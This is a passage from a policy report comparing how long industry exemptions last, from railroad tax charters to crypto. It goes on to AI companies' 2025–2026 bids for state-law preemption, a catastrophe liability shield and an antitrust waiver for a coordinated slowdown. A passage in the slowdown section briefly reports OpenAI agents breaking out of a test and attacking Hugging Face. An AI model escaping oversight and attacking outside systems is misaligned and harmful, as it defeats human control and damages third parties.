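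Critics say the new laws are too lenient and that the industry prefers the CFTC because it is far smaller than the SEC. The CFTC's budget is roughly a sixth of the SEC's, and it has little experience protecting small investors. Whether the new laws are weaker depends on the comparison. For stablecoins, the GENIUS Act added federal duties where there had been few. For tokens, the CLARITY Act would require less than securities law does but more than the SEC has enforced since February 2025. Consumer advocates would rather have the old law enforced, but for the moment nobody in Washington was enforcing it, so the companies could hold out for better terms in the Senate.

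## Comparing the cases, including those that failed

Crypto companies won most of their relief after January 2025, so it is too early to know how long it will last. Among the older industries, one exemption lasted less than four months and another nearly 149 years. The table lists fourteen of the main exemptions in the four industries. Where judges created the exemption, "who sought it" means who argued for it in court.

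| Exemption | Who sought it | Who granted it | In force | What ended or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Railroad's limit on property tax | Not recorded | Legislature, in a charter it could not amend | 1833 to about 1982 | Courts allowed an income tax (1946–47); sale of the company |
| Northeastern Railroad's tax exemption, South Carolina | Not recorded | Legislature, in a charter it could amend | 1850s to about 1872 | The state's reserved power |
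| Fellow-servant rule | Railroads and other employers | Judges | 1842 to 1908 for interstate railroads | Congress |
| Interstate freight rates free of state control | Railroads | Supreme Court | October 1886 to February 1887 | Congress regulated the rates itself |
| No duty on remote sellers to collect sales tax | Mail-order firms, later online ones | Supreme Court | 1967 to 2018 | The Court overruled itself |
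| Section 230 | AOL, civil-liberties groups | Congress; judges widened it | 1996 on | Judges, since 2008; Congress, in 2018 |
| Copyright safe harbor | Online services | Congress | 1998 on | Conditions from the start |
| Ban on internet access taxes and discriminatory taxes | Online retailers | Congress | 1998 on | Lapsed for a year; permanent since 2016 |
| Ridesharing category and overrides of city rules | Uber, Lyft | State regulators and legislatures | 2013 on | Insurance rules, from 2014 |
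| Contractor status for California's app drivers | Uber, Lyft, DoorDash | Voters | 2020 on | A court ruling (2023) and a bargaining law (2025) |
| End of SEC lawsuits over unregistered trading | Crypto companies | SEC, by dropping cases | 2025 on | State lawsuits |
| No tax reporting by decentralized exchanges | Crypto companies | Congress | 2025 on | Nothing so far |
| Approved stablecoins exempt from securities law | Stablecoin issuers | Congress | Signed 2025, effective by January 2027 | New duties from the start |
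| Tokenized-share platforms exempt from exchange rules | Trading platforms | SEC order | 2026, for five years | Nothing so far |

Five of the fourteen exemptions have ended. Of the nine still in force, six date from 2013 or later, so their survival proves little. Most of the evidence about what makes an exemption last comes from the five that ended and the three internet laws of the 1990s.

### What the lasting exemptions have in common

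The two railroad tax exemptions show how much legal form can matter. South Carolina could tax its railroad within about twenty years because it had reserved the power to change its charters. Georgia had not reserved that power in time, and its attempts to tax its railroad failed from 1874 to 1953. No other kind of exemption in the table withstood such a powerful opponent for so long.

The three exemptions that judges created lasted 66 years, 51 years and less than four months. Congress could have overridden any of them, so legal form cannot explain the difference. The shortest began in 1886, when the Supreme Court freed interstate railroad rates from state control. Farm groups and merchants had already been pressing for a federal law for over a decade. Injured brakemen had no such allies in 1842, when the 66-year exemption began. The 51-year exemption, for sales tax on mail orders, began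 in 1967. Shopkeepers had little reason to care about it then, and it was about thirty years old before online sellers became a serious threat to them.

An exemption that depends on a regulator's choice should be the weakest kind, though some do last. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a mining case. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer decided that an 1872 law allowed only one ore-processing site per mining claim. The industry spent two years asking Congress to reverse this and got an exception for a single mine. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees withdrew the restriction. A later administration could have restored it just as easily. The FCC's 1983 exemption of computer services from telephone access charges lasted longer. The agency proposed to end it in 1987 but dropped the proposal the next year after computer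 users protested.

Whether an exemption has an end date matters less than one might expect. Congress kept renewing the temporary internet tax ban, and the fellow-servant rule ended although it had no end date. Fixed terms did end some early privileges, such as the Georgia Railroad's initial seven-year exemption from all tax and the Maryland banks' immunity.

Most of the lasting exemptions were also protected by a veto point, a body whose approval opponents needed to repeal them. But opponents can go around a veto point. The House never voted on the shops' sales tax bill, so South Dakota took the question to the Supreme Court. Judges ruled against injured railroad workers for decades, so the workers' supporters turned to Congress. Judges have narrowed Section 230 while Congress has mostly left it unchanged. Georgia had no alternative, because the U.S. Supreme Court had the last word on whether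 the charter was a contract.

Customers helped Uber defeat the mayor of New York in 2015, but the victory lasted only three years. Online shoppers paid less for two decades because sellers did not collect sales tax, but that exemption also ended. The Georgia Railroad kept its tax privilege without any customers defending it.

How widely the harm was spread explains more about which exemptions lasted. The ban on taxing internet access cost states revenue, and few people outside state government objected. But the fellow-servant rule lasted 66 years, even though injuries such as crushed hands fell on particular workers and were easy to trace. The injured men had little money and, for much of that time, no strong organization. Whether the people harmed can fight back seems to matter more than how visible the harm is.

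The internet laws of the 1990s are the best test of this. Section 230 protects online companies from libel suits without conditions, while the copyright safe harbor, passed in the same decade for the same companies, imposes conditions. Film studios and record companies had lobbyists in the copyright negotiations, but people libeled by strangers had none when Section 230 passed in 1996. The comparison is imperfect because copyright was already a federal right with its own statute. Still, wealthy opponents also got results against Uber, when insurers helped close the gap in its coverage.

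### Requests that failed

Railroads, the internet, ridesharing and crypto are familiar because they grew. A large industry can afford to defend its exemptions, and people remember the ones it kept. An industry that was refused an exemption and then shrank would be much easier to forget. Studying only the industries that succeeded could make exemptions seem easier to win, and more important to growth, than they are.

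Carmakers and technology companies have been asking Congress for a law on driverless cars since 2017. That September the House passed, by voice vote, a bill that would have overridden state rules on how such cars perform. It would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet every federal safety standard. Several Democratic senators objected to the Senate version on safety grounds, and it never reached a floor vote.

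In February 2026 a House panel approved a new version by 12 votes to 11. It would set federal safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A trade group that represents Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, lobbied for it, and unions opposed it. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had sponsored the bill with a Republican, withdrew her name and voted no, though she said she was confident that a bipartisan law would come (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft would let companies put the cars into commercial service without even minimal federal safety evaluation. He also said it would require less crash reporting than federal regulators already required.

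After nine years of requests, Congress has still not passed a statute on the safety of autonomous vehicles. The 2026 bill would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Driverless trucks may get a federal statute sooner. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transportation bill that includes rules for them, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) calls these rules the first federal framework for driverless trucks, which would replace a patchwork of state rules. The wider bill was still in dispute in November, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that the Democrats' incoming House transportation leader had discouraged calls for a better bill.

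Driverless taxis spread without a national exemption because Arizona, California, Texas and other states allowed them. This weakens the argument that an industry needs such an exemption to grow, though companies without one are exposed to local refusals. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on November 12 a committee in Washington, D.C., killed a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis there. In response to mishaps, the federal government is drafting requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026).

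File-sharing services lost in a different way. After Napster closed, Grokster and StreamCast distributed free software that let people copy songs and films directly from each other's computers. When film studios and record companies sued, the services relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's video recorder, which held that a manufacturer is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement if the product has substantial legitimate uses. Two lower courts accepted this defense.

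In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the file-sharing services. It left the Sony rule in place but held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. The evidence of that aim was strong. The companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out pirated files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. Grokster closed that November, even though millions of users wanted it to continue.

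The Sony case shows that organized opponents do not always win. The studios were just as determined in 1984 but lost by five votes to four. They then asked Congress for a royalty on video recorders and didn't get it.

The four large industries also had many requests refused, including government enforcement of railroad pools, Peirce's safe harbor and, so far, the CLARITY Act. Opponents with money or votes were involved in most of these failures. Veto points make an exemption hard to pass but protect it afterward, so they help an industry only once it has won.

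### What larger studies found

Baumgartner and colleagues designed their study to avoid the bias toward famous cases. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years.

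| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Nothing changed on 59 percent of the issues. The Progressive Policy Institute calls the other 40 percent an "astonishing success rate" for a city where it is so hard to get anything done. That is reasonable, especially since lobbying on 62 of the issues began before the first two years and continued after them. Industries that can afford to keep lobbying have a better chance than the four-year figure suggests.

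According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure in lobbying. One reason is that most issues had wealthy interests on both sides. Business won nine of its eleven disputes with labor unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizen groups. The table, in which the opponents who got results were often other businesses, may therefore understate what other opponents can achieve.

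The president mattered more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that a typical proposal had a 24 percent chance of changing policy within two years if the administration was not defending the existing rule, and a 6 percent chance if it was. Crypto's gains after the 2024 election are consistent with this.

The advantage of the status quo makes an exemption harder to win, but also harder to repeal. This fits the long survival of the internet laws. But the study covered every kind of policy change, not just exemptions, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted disputes confined to courts and agencies. Federal judges, state judges or the SEC created five of the fourteen exemptions in the table.

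Congress also rarely repeals major laws. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Birkhead and Ragusa, 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No official list existed, so Birkhead and Ragusa compiled one from old newspapers and reference books (*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015).

The risk of repeal depends on a law's age. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, Jordan Ragusa described an earlier study in which he tracked the landmark laws of 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed at least one provision. According to Good Authority, the chance of such a repeal rose to about 13 percent per Congress ten years after a law passed, then fell to about 3 percent after forty years. If that pattern holds, the GENIUS Act will be most at risk around 2035, and the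 risk to Section 230 peaked in about 2006.

Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* (2020) examines when and why Congress undoes its own laws. *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa's summary of the results, reports that over sixty years, bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than bills to create, amend, renew or fund one. Sponsors of a new law can trade favors and adjust its terms to win votes, while a repeal offers little except a return to the old rule. A law's beneficiaries also organize to keep it.

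Repeals were most likely when a united party had just regained power after a long time in the minority. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. So critics who can prove that an exemption does harm may still have to wait for a change of power. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will have been out of power for only four years in the House and two in the Senate, and the president can veto their bills.

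Repeal figures understate how often exemptions end because they leave out court rulings, expired laws, and amendments that weaken a law without formally repealing it. Five of the exemptions in the table ended, but Congress formally repealed none of them. Tax laws are among the most frequently repealed, according to Ragusa and Birkhead, but that category includes laws that raise taxes as well as laws that remove them.

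A separate study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a federal spending program has a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or about one in ten over the decade, according to History News Network's *Five Myths About the Future of Obamacare*. Spending programs and exemptions both have beneficiaries who organize to defend them, but spending programs also need money from Congress, which exemptions usually do not.

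Fu and Phillips-Robins ask the narrower question of when Congress overrides state law. Looking at technologies from aviation to genetically modified food, they conclude that it seldom does so without replacing the state rules with a federal one. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers facing many different state labeling bills lobbied for a single national law. Congress wrote strict federal rules and let states enforce them but not change them. In 2016, Congress replaced Vermont's labels for genetically modified food with a much weaker federal standard, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect.

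They think a deal is most likely after state laws begin to conflict but before those laws are well established, when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule. Their evidence is a set of case studies, and they don't count how often Congress acted or refused. Congress acted in most of the cases, so the selection is biased in the same way as this report's four industries.

Section 230 and the internet tax ban are exceptions to their conclusion, because both override state law without putting a federal duty in its place. Congress passed them in the 1990s, when few states had rules for the online industry. The driverless-car bill would have set national safety standards and still divided the panel almost evenly, which shows that offering a federal replacement is not enough to win.

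### How much four industries can show

The fourteen exemptions amount to fewer than fourteen independent cases. Congress passed all three internet laws between 1996 and 1998, when both parties were enthusiastic about the new industry. Both tax charters predate the Civil War, so the effect of a contract is hard to separate from that of the period. Four of the six newest exemptions are less than two years old.

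The dates are also partly a matter of judgment, especially for Section 230, which courts have weakened but not ended. A list with more state laws or more failed companies could give quite different averages.

*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) has a similar problem, with even fewer cases. It studies the only three major campaigns since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure of Congress, which targeted Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and part of a 1947 labor law. Only the campaign against Prohibition succeeded. Mayhew and Yan argue that extreme cases can still suggest explanations, and they present their own as conjectures. None of the three campaigns targeted an industry's exemption, which suggests that most exemptions never matter enough to voters to provoke such a campaign.

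The internet tax ban shows that a sunset clause does not reliably end an exemption, and Grokster shows that having millions of users does not always save a company. But four industries are too few to estimate how likely a new exemption is to pass or how many years it will last. The claim that the existing rule usually wins has the strongest support, because it rests on a random sample as well as on these histories. The claim that wealthy opponents can narrow an exemption sooner than injured individuals can rests mostly on a handful of cases, and Sony's victory over the film studios is evidence against it.

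## What AI companies asked for in 2025 and 2026

AI companies asked for relief from state AI laws, from lawsuits over catastrophes, and from the antitrust rules that limit agreements between competitors. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these exemptions, but California, New York and Illinois had adopted safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The companies often disagreed with each other, and some of the broadest proposals came from politicians.

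### The ten-year moratorium

In March 2025, the White House invited comments on its AI policy. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from them. Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models.

In May, House Republicans went further with a budget bill that would have barred states and cities, for ten years, from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems in interstate commerce. It made exceptions for criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so companies would have taken on no obligations in return. The House passed it 215 to 214.

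In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband grants. States would have to suspend their AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in new money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, then negotiated a shorter version with him. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, unless those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

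Critics pointed out that a company could use that phrase to challenge almost any child-safety law. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after it became public and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed.

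Anthropic had opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it publicly, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that most other technology executives were trying to win favor with the new administration and influence it from within.

### The defense bill and the executive order

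That fall, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. President Trump supported the ban, but members of both parties objected, and negotiators left it out of the text they published in early December. Congress had extended the internet tax ban through similar annual bills, but that ban was already in force.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also asked the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider whether their existing powers overrode state rules.

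An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The president could only threaten lawsuits, which the government might lose, and withhold money where Congress had given him discretion. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026 as a seven-part framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) quotes the framework's main claim about states, that they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. The framework also recommended stopping states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. It had no legal force, so Congress would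 have had to pass a law to put it into effect.

### A three-year version

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more members from each party. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would have stayed in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

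Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have had to cover cybersecurity and the risk of a model used inside the company evading oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

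An explanation from Trahan's office listed the state laws the draft would displace. California would have lost its requirement that developers summarize their training data, along with part of its law on watermarks. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

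Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He was right about the three safety laws. The draft would have allowed much higher fines than New York's, but it would have prevented a state that learned about a new danger from adding a rule on how companies build models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

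By November, Trahan had moved away from a ceiling. Her revisions that month to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let stricter state laws stand. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, but states could respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress.

In September, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still considering a Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In exchange, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

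If passed, such a bill would give the companies the single national standard they wanted, but it would also give the federal government a veto over their products, a power no state has adopted. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a panel with a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate was still divided over preemption in early December.

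### A liability shield for catastrophes

In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill proposed a safe harbor for developers of frontier models, which it defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the results for each new model. The protocol would cover how the company tests its models and what it does about the risks it finds. The company could redact trade secrets from both documents.

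Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either by contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed 60 people and injured nobody else, SB 3444 would not have applied, and the families could have sued the developer for negligence. If it killed 150, the bill would have blocked their claims unless they could show that the developer had been at least reckless. Companies would therefore have had the most protection in the worst disasters. Unlike the nuclear accident cap, the bill set up no compensation fund.

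The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for harm after release, but a developer could publish this plan, ignore it, and still qualify for the shield unless its neglect was reckless. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in risk from one it had already evaluated.

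Under the Illinois bill, a company that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had proposed much the same arrangement to Governor Gavin Newsom of California in August 2025. The Illinois bill went further because it would have given companies that met these terms protection from lawsuits as well as credit for complying with state rules. The law would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

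### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill, warning of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that might not improve safety. The company also said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Her argument supports common safety standards better than it supports the shield, because a state could accept European or federal paperwork without taking away an injured person's right to sue.

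Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That slightly overstated it, since a reckless developer would have remained liable and the exemption would not have applied to smaller accidents. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies doing very dangerous work are typically liable whatever their state of mind. For such work, the bill would have replaced one of the strictest liability standards in American law with one of the most lenient.

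Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would have been liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore willing to support some new liability, although its main customers are businesses, so a rule about children would probably affect it less than a company with a popular consumer chatbot.

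Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a critic of SB 3444, suggested that states could instead require AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Another critic, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on stricter liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, warned against copying the nuclear system without its safety regulation. He said scientists broadly know how to prevent reactor accidents but have no similar agreement about AI.

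Cunningham conceded in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate moved the bill's committee deadline three times, and on May 22 the bill went back to the Assignments Committee without a recorded committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That month the legislature passed a different AI safety bill, SB 315, which became law.

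### A waiver so that rivals could slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called on leading companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

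Anthropic could take the first step in his plan alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he warned that some of this would be "legally challenging". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

The legal obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Three companies could lawfully stop training larger models for six months if each decided to do so independently. If they agreed to stop, customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Good motives may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive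 bidding.

Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial work, such as joint safety tests. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, his *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) considered whether antitrust law would prevent one. Sharing test results carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to limit progress, because labs that share a safety method can still compete.

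Amodei proposed that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not think officials needed to take part. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but such a promise would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can also enforce the Sherman Act. Full protection would need a statute. Congress passed a similar one in 2015, letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have extended that law through fiscal year 2035.

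Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that year's defense bill before Amodei's essay made the subject controversial. Even a waiver limited to safety conversations could cover a great deal if those conversations included how fast each company may develop AI.

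OpenAI did not join Amodei's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the slowdown. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said the company did not currently think a waiver was necessary. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety risks for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). Both companies could be right if OpenAI was referring to shared safety work and Amodei to an agreement to limit progress.

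### What Bessent refused

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the government should not give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build. By his account, the labs would all like to slow down but wanted "a waiver on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated his refusal on television the following week, rejecting a "liability shield" for the companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

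Bessent seems to have combined two requests. Amodei wanted a waiver protecting against antitrust suits, which would not have stopped people injured by an AI system from suing. OpenAI had supported protection from injury claims, but in a state bill that was unrelated to a slowdown and had stalled in May. Anthropic opposed that bill. Bracken and Wright both mention the two requests alongside Bessent's testimony, and neither names a company that had asked Washington for protection from injury claims.

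He may have meant antitrust liability, but then his main argument does not apply, because companies can be allowed to discuss safety and still be held responsible for the harm they cause. His argument works well against SB 3444. It also conflicts with part of the administration's own March framework, which would have stopped states from penalizing developers for other people's misuse of their models.

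FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the request by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when leading AI companies seek an antitrust waiver. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, accused the companies of stoking fears of doom to justify a cartel. The worry is reasonable, since a slowdown among the leaders could also protect their lead and keep prices high. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had already warned companies in April not to break the law by sharing information and collaborating.

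Bessent also said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted. Each lab can do so on its own, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without a waiver. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement.

Trump rejected the slowdown. At the end of September, however, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies got no antitrust waiver, and breaking a voluntary promise of this kind carries no specific legal penalty.

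### Duties the states adopted

While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, three states wrote laws similar to one another. The main duties in these laws apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
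| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California also protects whistleblowers, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These sums are small for companies of this size, so the requirement to publish and report probably matters more than the fines. Once a company publishes its testing plan, outsiders can check whether it follows the plan. In California, a company that breaks its own published framework also violates the law.

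Illinois went further by requiring annual audits. The bill also requires catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. It passed with overwhelming support from both parties and the backing of AI companies, Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards governments had built around cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

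The three laws create no new right to sue, but they leave victims' existing rights in place. A family harmed by a frontier model would still rely on ordinary negligence or product-liability law, and could use the company's published framework as evidence of what it knew about the risk. Under SB 3444, the company could have used much the same documents to block such a suit.

### What the companies accept

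The companies accepted SB 315, which suggests that they object less to published plans and audits than to liability or conflicting rules. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April that the company would work with states on a consistent framework, with penalties similar to those in California and New York. OpenAI has since endorsed mandatory outside verification of safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself.

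David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would favor it over competitors. The state laws give this accusation only limited support, because their $500 million threshold excludes most startups. An expensive federal testing system could favor the largest companies more than these laws do, especially if those companies helped design it.

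The most important disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic has been over what a company should get in return for following safety rules. In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that offered protection from lawsuits, while Anthropic supported publishing safety plans without that protection. Some Democrats in Congress want to make developers easier to sue instead. One House member has drafted a bill to do this for people harmed by AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

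## What the record predicts for AI safety duties

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the exemptions AI companies wanted, so any forecast of how long an exemption would last has to assume that one passes. Four industries are too few to calculate odds. In the predictions below, high confidence means about an 80% chance, and moderate confidence means somewhat more than 50%.

### How long each exemption would last

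| Exemption | Prediction if granted | Confidence | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield for catastrophes | Lasts at least 20 years unless a disaster comes first | Moderate | An appeals court lets victims sue over a model's design |
| Federal ceiling with no end date | Lasts at least 20 years | High | The federal agency stops writing or enforcing its own rules |
| Three-year moratorium on state laws | Congress renews it at least once | Moderate | Leaders put an extension into a spending or defense bill |
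| Non-enforcement by a federal agency | Ends within a year of the other party taking the White House | Moderate | A state sues over conduct the agency tolerates |
| Safe harbor with conditions | Lasts at least 20 years | Moderate | No company ever loses the protection |

The prediction for a liability shield is based on Section 230, which lasted 12 years before a court cut it back significantly and 22 years before Congress did. Frequent lawsuits gave judges many chances to reconsider it. A shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would seldom reach a court because it would cover only disasters. The nuclear accident cap has gone untested since 1957 for the same reason. A catastrophe shield would therefore probably stay intact until the first disaster and then lose much of its strength. After the Minot derailment, Congress took five years to let victims sue over breaches of federal rules,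 but it applied the change retroactively to that accident. A shield that also covered everyday harm, such as a chatbot's advice to a teenager, would weaken sooner.

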